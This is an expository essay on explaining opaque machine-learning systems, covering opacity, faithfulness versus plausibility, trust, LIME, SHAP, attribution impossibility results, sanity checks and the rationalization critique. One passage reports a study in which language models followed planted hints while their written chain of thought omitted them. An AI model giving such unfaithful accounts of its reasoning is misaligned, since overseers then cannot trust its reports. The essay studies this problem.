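# What an explanation is worth when it cannot be guaranteed correct: standards for explaining opaque systems

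## Opaque systems and the kinds of explanation they can be given

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why machine-learning systems give the outputs they do. These systems are hard to explain because engineers don't write their rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs fit a set of examples, and people can't read reasons from the finished numbers. Lenders, hospitals and courts use machine learning anyway, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on explaining it from 2017 to 2021. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) classes the vast majority of the field's work as approximations, meaning simplified versions of decision procedures that are often too complicated for anyone to comprehend. An approximation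 can be wrong, and nobody can fully check one for a system of this size. Researchers therefore disagree about what such explanations are worth. The debate includes philosophers, who have argued for much longer about what explaining is, and safety engineers, who have to approve aircraft and reactors without proof that nothing will fail.

Suppose a bank runs a loan application through a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units connected in layers. The network returns a score below the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. A second program then probes the network from outside and gives the applicant a reason, "income too low". This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards without changing the system. Nobody at the bank can confirm it by reading the network. What must be true for the explanation to be useful depends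 on who wants it. The applicant would like to know whether a raise would help. The loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the refusal, the bank's engineers want to know whether the network has learned an irrelevant pattern, and an ombudsman may ask whether the bank treated the applicant fairly.

### Opaque to whom

An applicant may not understand why a bank's system refused them. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* identifies three possible causes. The owner may keep the system secret, the person looking at it may lack the training to read code or mathematics, or the system may be so large and its parts so entangled that even its builders cannot say why a given input led to a given output. Disclosure solves the first problem and an expert adviser solves the second, but neither solves the third. Even if the bank published every parameter of its network, the applicant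 still wouldn't know the reason for the refusal. In the strict sense, an opaque system is one whose makers cannot say why it gives a particular output.

The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for not defining opacity itself. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind: a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. This makes opacity a relation between a system and a person, and *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) builds on that by distinguishing three kinds. Müller calls opacity shallow when the bank could find out its reasons but tells the applicant only that the system has decided. Opacity is standard when the bank's own analysts do not know the reasons either, and deep when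 they could not know them whatever effort they made. The applicant's experience is the same in all three cases, but shallow opacity reflects the bank's power over its customers, and ending it requires no explanation method.

Complexity also causes two kinds of opacity, which *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) distinguishes, following Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the data gave rise to the parameters, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why the model turns an input into an output. The explanation "income too low" addresses only inference opacity. It doesn't explain how the network came to weigh income as it does, which a bank would badly want to know if it had trained the network on years of its own prejudiced lending.

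### What the explanation is about

"Why did the network refuse?" can be a question about the network's computation. The answer might be that the income figure, as the layers processed it, lowered the score below the cut-off. Engineers can probe that claim by changing the figure and running the application again. A question about the computation can concern either how the trained model functions in general or how it behaved in a particular case, a distinction drawn by Mittelstadt and colleagues. An explanation of one refusal may be little help to the bank in understanding the next.

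Most people who ask why a system produced an output want a justification, not just a list of causes. Müller gives the example of a customer who learns that a system has rejected a credit card application. Either kind of answer can be given without the other. Hatherley and colleagues concede to the critics of post-hoc explanation that showing how a model reached its output does not show that anyone ought to accept the output, and they add that this would hold even if the explanation replicated the model's reasoning exactly. Suppose an explanation correctly identifies income as the reason a network refused a nurse with a permanent contract. If income is a poor guide to default among such nurses, the refusal is still a mistake.

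A good justification for a decision need not be anyone's actual reason for it. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who rejects an upgrade to the firm's technical infrastructure, citing the budget, when the real motive is fear for the manager's own role. If money really is short, the budget is still a good reason to refuse. But it cannot guide action, because the manager would still refuse if the money became available. An applicant who is told "income too low" is in the same position as the manager's staff if that is a good justification but not the actual reason.

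The explanation "income too low" can be true of the network but misleading about borrowers, because it may suggest that low income makes people default. Training required the network only to find patterns that predict default, whether or not they reflect causes. Perhaps insecure work produces both low income and missed payments. The network could then predict rather well from income, but this would give no reason to think that a one-off rise in income would make anyone a safer borrower.

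### What a guarantee would cover

A guarantee is a demonstration, such as a proof, that a stated claim holds in every case it covers. Anyone who demands one should say which claim they want guaranteed. The claim could be that the explanation is faithful, meaning that income played the role inside the network that the printed line implies. It could be that the network meets its specification, the written statement of what its makers require of it. For instance, the bank might require that raising the income figure alone never turns an approval into a refusal. Or the claim could be that this output is right, meaning that this applicant would have defaulted.

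None of these guarantees either of the others. A network can obey the income rule for every possible application and still reject someone who would have repaid the loan in full. A rejection can also be correct by luck. A perfectly faithful explanation can reveal that a network breaks its specification, which is one of the more useful things an explanation can do.

The claim about the single output is the hardest to settle because it concerns the applicant's future, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody can find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank can estimate the system's reliability, meaning how often its outputs are right in the conditions where the bank uses it. But even that estimate rests mostly on the loans the bank granted.

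### Incomplete and false explanations

If the network also used the applicant's debts and short time in the current job (eight months), the explanation "income too low" is incomplete, and the bank can fix it by adding detail. If the network instead gave income no weight and used postcode, which in that city tracks income closely, the explanation is false. Adding detail would only make it seem more plausible, so the bank has to withdraw it.

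An explanation is not bad just because it leaves something out, since every explanation does. The psychological study *How people detect incomplete explanations* starts from the observation that any causal explanation can be elaborated further. People still rate some explanations as more complete than others. The study proposes that they consider an explanation complete when it lets them build a single mental model of what happened, and incomplete when they have to keep several in mind. If that is right, most applicants will consider "income too low" complete and stop asking, because it gives them one clear picture.

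An incomplete explanation can be entirely true, but it can be hard to determine exactly what it states. Suppose a bank rejects an application and gives the reason "income too low." On the weakest reading, this means that the applicant's income lowered the score. A stronger reading is that a higher income would have brought approval if the rest of the application had stayed the same. An even stronger reading is that income was the only factor that counted. If the applicant also has heavy debts, the first claim may be true and the other two false. An applicant who assumes that a higher income would bring approval may then spend a year trying to get a raise and be rejected again, even though the bank's explanation was true on the weakest reading. Anyone who defends a partial explanation as true should therefore specify what it does and does not claim.

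Researchers have tried to distinguish omission from falsehood through experiments on language models, which can write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small and medium-sized models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours an answer other than the model's original one. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time, which earlier work had counted as unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava then sampled each model many times. With the professor's remark, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts mentioned the hint came close to 0.9 for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. When the hint was a data tag, or black squares beside the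 suggested answer, extra attempts made little difference. Where extra attempts made a mention more likely, they take the original omission as a sign of incompleteness, because any short account of a vast computation has to compress it. Where extra attempts didn't help, they suspect another cause.

That is reasonable evidence about what a model can mention. It is less useful to a reader who has only one text, because if the model's first attempt leaves something out, mentioning it in the fifteenth does not make the first any more accurate.

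*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead makes completeness one of three requirements for faithful reasoning. On this account, a written chain of reasoning can be necessary, meaning that the answer causally depends on it, and still omit important information from the question. Part of the disagreement is over what "faithful" means. Under either definition, a reader needs to know whether what the explanation states is true and how much it leaves out.

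### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the system computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked other language processing researchers to stop conflating the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since an unconvincing one would at least make the judge cautious.

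"Income too low" is a very plausible explanation, but only because of what everybody knows about lenders. It would be just as plausible if the network had used postcode instead. Critics who call after-the-fact explanations mere rationalizations have in mind this gap between plausibility and faithfulness. The gap is also why Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness. People who could see whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

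Better user performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights parts of a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they follow the system more often when it is right and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed. An explanation can therefore improve decisions even when it is false by design. The highlights work as a disguised confidence score, and an open confidence score would do the same job without the falsehood. They might help a loan officer who only has to catch bad refusals, but they wouldn't help an engineer repair the network.

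An approximation loses information by definition, so it will differ from the model on some input and cannot be strictly faithful. Critics can refute any method by finding such an input, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought unproductive. They wanted a way to say that a method is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps only for certain tasks or regions of inputs. Six years later, researchers still have not agreed on how to measure this. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

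### Trust and accountability

If plausibility and faithfulness can come apart, so can a reader's confidence and the system's merits. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts. Trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever receives the trust. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, illustrate the gap with Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification and whose patients very likely trusted her. The opposite failure occurs when prejudice leads people to doubt somebody competent. (Many philosophers would add that trust proper involves an expectation of goodwill or commitment, and that towards a lamp or a scoring network people can have only reliance. The gap is there on either view.)

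More trust is therefore a poor target. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing written with the banker James Bardrick, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that what we should want with companies is well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. Nobody thinks the victims of the fraudster Bernie Madoff should have trusted him more. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) counts trust in a model as warranted if a change in the model's trustworthiness would change the trust. The bank might replace its network with a much worse one without telling the loan officers, while the explanation program goes on printing tidy lines. If the officers feel exactly as confident as before, their earlier confidence was also unwarranted, however good the earlier network was.

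Applicants can hardly run that test themselves, so they depend on somebody who can make the bank answer. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the bank. Müller's aim is likewise for the people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it, rather than for the system to explain its own reasoning. The forum might be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman, and in some places the law also gives the applicant a claim to an explanation. Publishing the network's parameters would not be enough, because transparency alone does not ensure that anyone in particular will scrutinise them. Bovens also requires that consequences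 be possible, though not that they be imposed, because without that possibility the bank would only be providing information.

A forum with such powers can use an explanation even when it has no reason to believe it. An ombudsman who reads "income too low" as the reason for a refusal can have the bank rerun the application with a higher income or ask to see refused applicants who earned more, and can hold a bad answer against the bank. By giving that reason, the bank commits itself to a claim that others can challenge, even though nobody can prove it correct.

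The ombudsman can make such a challenge more effectively by knowing where explanations of this kind tend to fail. Mittelstadt and colleagues say people can trust an approximation only if they know over which domain it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. How much of this someone needs to know depends on what they will do with the explanation. An engineer who treats "income too low" as a lead and checks it can tolerate many wrong leads, but an applicant who plans a year around it needs it to be right. For which uses does an explanation help even though nobody can show it is correct, and what must its users know about its errors?

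## How approximate explanations are made and where they go wrong

A program can print "income too low" without examining the network's internals. It runs the network on altered copies of the application, records how the score changes and summarizes the results. The summary is usually an attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. LIME and SHAP are among the best-known methods for computing attributions, and both are simple enough to show where errors arise.

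### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier from the outside. A network's behaviour as a whole may be far too complicated for a simple model to match, but close to one particular input it may be nearly linear. LIME therefore fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around that input. This is a surrogate model, and people read its parts as the explanation. To explain one refused loan, the program does the following:

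1. It makes many altered copies of the application, switching off a random selection of features each time. In a text, this means deleting words. On a loan form, it could mean replacing the applicant's income with a typical one.
2. It runs the network on every copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which shrinks as the copy gets less like the real application.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few of the features. The coefficients are the attribution.

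In symbols, let f be the network, x the real application and g the surrogate. LIME looks for the g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The sum runs over the altered copies. z is a copy in the form the network accepts, and z′ is the same copy written with a one for each feature left on and a zero for each one switched off. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K features, so K limits the length of the explanation.

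The paper that introduced LIME describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME attributed a prediction to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. That attribution might have been wrong, but it was easy to check against the data. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

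Several choices in this procedure belong to the user and not to the network. Someone has to decide what counts as a feature, and a bad choice can put the real reason out of reach. Ribeiro and colleagues give the case of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain. Someone also has to choose σ. If the network's behaviour bends sharply even inside the neighbourhood, no straight line will fit it, and they suggest measuring the misfit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. The copies are random, too, so a second run can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting of a LIME explanation brings in uncertainty of its own, which users should not overlook. (Some philosophers defend the straight line as an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that makes a real pattern easier to grasp.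 That defence needs the pattern to be there.)

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weighting by nearness is a rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced it with a rule based on Shapley values, a method from 1950s game theory for dividing a sum of money among players who earned it together. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when they join, taken over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time. The method explains a prediction by treating the features as the players and the output as the money.

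Let M be the number of features and v(S) the output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. The scores and a baseline must add up to the model's output, which they call local accuracy. A missing feature must score zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall. This guarantee covers only how the output is divided among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the solution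 is unique only once v, the function that assigns a value to each combination of features, is fixed, and that the choice of v matters.

The function v is hard to define because a network trained on complete applications has no output for an application without an income. SHAP defines v(S) as the expected output given the known features, which is the average over applicants who share those features and differ in the rest. Estimating that average properly requires knowing how all the features vary together. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer two optional simplifications, which are to assume that the features are independent of one another, or to assume that the model is linear as well. Under the independence assumption, the program may pair forty years in one job with the age of a student, and the network's score for this impossible applicant goes into the explanation.

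Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. A form with twenty features has more than a million sets, so programs evaluate a sample of them instead. One such program, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients would be Shapley values. A SHAP score can therefore be inaccurate because of the sampling or the independence assumption, and even an accurate score may not measure what its reader wants to know.

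### Two machines with the same attribution

Exact Shapley values can have this last problem even in a tiny system. Suppose machine A fails only if parts 1 and 2 are both faulty, while machine B fails if either is. The output is 1 for a machine that has failed and 0 for one that works.

| Faulty parts | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Part 1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Part 2 only | 0 | 1 |
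| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that both parts are faulty in each machine, so both machines have failed, and take a machine without faults as the baseline. There are only two orders in which the faults can arrive, and each counts for half:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Part 1 scores ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ in machine A and ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ in machine B. The two parts play the same role in each machine, so part 2 also scores ½ in both.

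Now repair part 1. Machine A works again and machine B doesn't.

The attribution correctly accounted for the whole failure and treated the two parts equally, and it would have given zero to a third part that made no difference. But in machine A, whichever fault comes second causes the whole failure, while in machine B, whichever comes first does. Averaging over the orders gives both machines the same scores, so nobody can recover this difference from them. The machines differ in the interaction between the parts, v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which is 1 for machine A and −1 for machine B.

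LIME's coefficients depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If all four rows of the table count equally, a least-squares fit gives each part a coefficient of ½ in both machines. If the neighbourhood shrinks until the fault-free row hardly counts, the coefficients approach 1 for each part in machine A and 0 for each part in machine B. These coefficients correctly predict the effect of a single repair. But a mechanic who took the zeros to mean that the parts don't matter would leave machine B broken, when repairing both parts would fix it.

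Suppose one bank's network refuses only loan applicants who have both a low income and heavy debts, while another's refuses applicants who have either. Explanations of the two networks' decisions could give the same scores for an applicant with both, although a raise would help only at the first bank.

### What attributions can fail to predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general among attribution methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. In a linear one, the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input. For any moderately rich class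 of models, such as neural networks, these methods can fail to improve on random guessing about how the model behaves. The theorems apply to describing a model's behaviour near an input, spotting features it should not be using, and advising people on how to get a different decision. In the example of the two machines, someone who knows only that the scores are ½ and ½ can do no better than chance at guessing whether one repair will be enough.

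The theorems show that an attribution can be useless and that one cannot tell when from the scores alone, but they do not show that attributions are useless on most networks. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the user define the task and then run the model repeatedly, which can work better than many complex attribution methods.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, goes further and argues that exact SHAP scores can rank features in a misleading order. Its main example is a small decision tree that a college uses to predict how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students it predicts seven if they study arts and come from an urban household, four if they study arts and come from elsewhere, and none if they study anything else. For an honours student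 from an urban household who studies science, only her honours status matters to the prediction, because changing her household or field of study would not change it. Yet if all twelve possible kinds of student are weighted equally, the Shapley formula gives her honours status a score of exactly 0, her urban household 1/12 and her field of study −1/2.

Honours status scores zero because its effects cancel out. In some orders, learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities, because it rules out the busy arts students. In others it raises the number, because a science student without honours would take up nothing. If the tree predicted two and three activities for the arts students instead of four and seven, honours status would score 5/18 and become the most important feature, although the tree's predictions for honours students would stay the same.

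A defender of SHAP can correctly reply that the scores measure how this student's details move the prediction away from the average student's, and that the arts students are relevant to that. But this makes SHAP scores the wrong guide for the many readers of a bar chart who will want to know what would have to change for the prediction to change.

How often feature scores mislead depends on how strictly "misleading" is defined. *Explainability is Not a Game* checks every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features for several kinds of misleading score. The most common kind appears in over 99% of the functions, while a complete reversal, in which every feature that matters scores zero and every feature that doesn't matter gets a nonzero score, appears in none. The article also cites experiments on larger classifiers that found almost no correlation between the feature rankings from tools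 like SHAP and the exact rankings. It argues for explanations that logic can verify, which come with guarantees but require much more computing.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it.

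They then measured the disagreement by applying six methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset, from the COMPAS system for predicting reoffending, has seven features per defendant. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of German loan applications, which has twenty features. It was severe on news texts, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the eleven top words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches of the picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that scored single pixels had one of 0.001.

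Some of these measures need careful interpretation. One is the share of top features that two methods have in common. When each method lists its top five out of seven features, any two lists must share at least three, so a high share is weak evidence that the methods agree.

Two methods can also disagree when both are correct, because they answer different questions. In machine B, a LIME fit in a very small neighbourhood gives each part a score near 0, while the Shapley formula gives each part ½. More worryingly, when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses either appealed to an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing. Practitioners have no good way to choose between two methods unless they know which question each one answers.

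### Explanations of untrained networks

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on saliency maps, which were then a popular way of explaining image classifiers. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the classifier. The team replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and computed new maps after each step.

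Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave the same maps however much of the network the team had randomized. GradCAM and simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed the test. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores lost all relation to the originals almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, so someone judging by eye could have missed the damage. An edge detector, a program that traces outlines and uses no network, also made pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

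In a second test, networks were trained on shuffled labels, so they could only memorize their examples. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

Later work has weakened the case against that method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomization test depend on the images. It uses pictures with more than one object, where only one object determines the label. On these, both simple gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A picture with a single object on a blank background may be a poor test, since a map has little else to highlight. A failed test is therefore a strong reason to suspect the method, but it takes some work to find out whether the method or the test images caused the failure.

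*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the concern to methods that examine the inside of a network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "active" regions because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects comparable results from AI research, in which several families of methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

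Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's internal activity. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer. That accuracy alone doesn't show that BERT represents sentiment, because no layer did significantly better than the same probes trained on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better on the real model than on the copies only in the middle layers. Probes can work on a random network because it can pass along information that is already in the words.

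The control can also confirm a finding. In another language model, the researchers probed for the latitude and longitude of named places. Much of that information was present before the first layer, but by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead of the randomized versions. The calculation is simple. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

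Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Passing the test shows that the result depends on something the network learned, but not that the researcher has described it correctly or that the network uses it.

### Stability and agreement

Nobody has an answer key for the explanation of a large network, but people can still check whether a method contradicts itself or other methods. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria. Explanation method robustness applies to one method at a time. The method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. If z stands for an input together with its output, X(z) for the explanation, and d′ and d for measures of distance between cases and between explanations, then

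- if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ
- if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) > δ′

Explanatory robustness applies to several methods with the same goal. Their explanations must agree when the methods explain the same case, and must differ when one method explains a very different case from another. Schuster and Boge want each method to meet the first criterion before its agreement with others counts. They apply both criteria to whole models as well as single cases, and they read the 2018 saliency results as a failure to give different explanations for different models.

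Giving different cases different explanations matters as much as giving similar cases similar ones. A program that printed "income too low" after every refusal would be perfectly stable, and two such programs would always agree. But two very different applicants can be refused for the same reason, so Schuster and Boge allow a weaker requirement, that different cases rarely get similar explanations. They leave the tolerances to be set in context, which is sensible but gives whoever sets them a lot of freedom.

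Their paper contains no new experiments, and they accept that consistency does not ensure correctness. The studies they cite show that explanations which fail the criteria are untrustworthy, but nobody has yet measured how much more often explanations are right when they pass. This is worth measuring because, in the case of the two machines, every method that computes exact Shapley values from the same baseline will agree on ½ and ½, but those values don't show whether one repair is enough.

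Agreement is good evidence only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, gives the standard argument from the philosophy of science that a result reached by independent methods is unreliable only if all of them went wrong. Two independent methods that each err in 30% of cases will both err in only 9%, but that figure can be as high as 30% if they share the assumption that causes the errors. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input. Integrated Gradients is also built from gradients and inputs, so the agreement is weak support for either method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a network so that explanation methods agree. Engineers may have good reasons to do this, but the agreement is then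 partly a product of the training and no longer an independent check.

Hancox-Li also argues that robustness matters to the extent that people want to learn about real patterns in the world. Someone who wants to know only how one model calculates may need less of it. The difference is clearest in what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict equally well from the same data but work differently. Among equally accurate models of reoffending, for example, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. A faithful explanation showing that one such model relies little on race is therefore no evidence that race is unimportant in general.

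For a bank, this means that two equally good networks might refuse the same applicant, one because of income and the other because of postcode. Both explanations can be faithful. An engineer repairing the first network needs the first explanation, however fragile it is across models. An applicant is likely to take either one as a fact about borrowers, and Hancox-Li argues that giving laypeople one explanation while keeping quiet about a hundred equally good alternatives miseducates them. (It also lets an organization pick the model with the most presentable explanation.)

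A harder case is when the explanation changes although the model stays the same. Hancox-Li cites experiments in which tiny changes to the input left the model's output steady but drastically changed its LIME and Shapley explanations. This instability is probably often a defect, but not always. A function's value can stay nearly the same while its slope changes direction, and an accurate account of the slope should then change too. Even so, instability shows that the explanation holds only over a very small range of inputs.

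### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first declare which questions about the system the explanation has to answer, which forms of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over those questions:

L(e) = E[D(q(system), Sₑ(q))]

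Here q is a question such as "what would the output be if this value were higher?", q(system) is the true answer, Sₑ(q) is the answer the explanation predicts, and D is the gap between them. LIME's objective has the same general form, with the altered copies as the questions and the weights setting how much each one counts.

Error bars show how much an estimate may vary with the sample, but they don't capture other ways an explanation can go wrong. Even the best available explanation may fit badly, or the measured quantity may not be the one the claim is about. The paper focuses mainly on cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so collecting more data of the same kind won't help researchers choose between them.

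Its example is close to machine B. A small network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off the second unit and finds that the first reproduces the output perfectly, while another switches off the first and finds that the second does too. Their explanations both fit every observation and are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Settling the matter takes a new kind of experiment, such as forcing one unit to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1 whichever unit they force, so an explanation has to include both. Until somebody runs that experiment, the researchers can honestly report only that either path is enough to explain the data.

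Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, but they must declare the choice so that others can object to it. In large networks, where backup paths may operate only in some circumstances, nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish between the rival explanations.

A bank that followed this advice would have to print more than "income too low". It might report that its network would have approved the same application with an income £4,000 higher, that this held in 93 of 100 reruns with small changes to the other figures, and that paying off a certain debt would also have led to approval.

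## Whether a false model can give real understanding

LIME describes a neural network as a weighted sum of features, although the network is not a weighted sum. Some critics would reject the explanation for this reason alone, even if the bank reports its error rate honestly. They call such explanations rationalizations, meaning plausible reasons supplied after the fact. But physicists and biologists also use models they know to be false, and they seem to learn a great deal from them. If what justifies their use of false models also applies to the bank, the falsehood in a LIME explanation may do no harm.

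### The rationalization objection

The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), reconstructs the critics' argument from three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a model that computes a different function from the opaque system.
2. It represents the opaque system imperfectly, so the two sometimes give different outputs.
3. A model that differs from the system in both these ways probably gives no significant understanding of it.

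The critics conclude that post-hoc explanations give no significant understanding.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) put the objection more harshly in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, calling post-hoc explanation "fool's gold". A second algorithm produces reasons for the first one's outputs, but these need not be the actual reasons or have any causal connection with them. Doctors who read them are left with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better. Fleisher's version of the objection concludes only that the understanding is too slight to be useful, which is easier to defend and would still be reason enough to reject the methods.

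In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that "explanations must be wrong." She reasons that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original any more.

Rudin's argument holds for explanations as she defines them, as second models built to replicate most of the first model's behaviour. But a bank can explain a refusal without building a replica. Suppose it runs the network once on the same application with £4,000 more income, and reports that this version would have been approved. The report is exactly true, although it leaves out nearly everything about the network and nobody could use it to process the next application. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly argue that a program can compute such alternative cases exactly, so the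 main worry is whether they are relevant to the person asking. Rudin's argument therefore shows that a short explanation of a large network must omit things, but not that it must misstate them unless it claims to reproduce the whole network.

An explanation can be inadequate because of what it omits, even if everything it shows is correct. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps look essentially the same. Each may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but neither explains why the network would classify them as a dog and not a flute.

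Rudin also argues that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, one can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either. Neither conclusion necessarily follows. People sensibly use weather forecasts that are wrong a tenth of the time. Whether to trust an explanation depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the reader can spot one. A reader who distrusts the explanation may also have other reasons to trust the black box, such as a long record of correct outputs.

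A stronger argument in the same paper is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs for entirely different reasons. For example, a model might predict reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race might copy the predictions closely and suggest that the model predicts an arrest because the defendant is black. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending, and then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. A surrogate like this could agree with the model 90% of the time and still give the wrong reason every time. Rudin would rather call these models "summaries of predictions" or "trends". This proposal is sensible, but it is also a concession, because a summary of predictions can be true.

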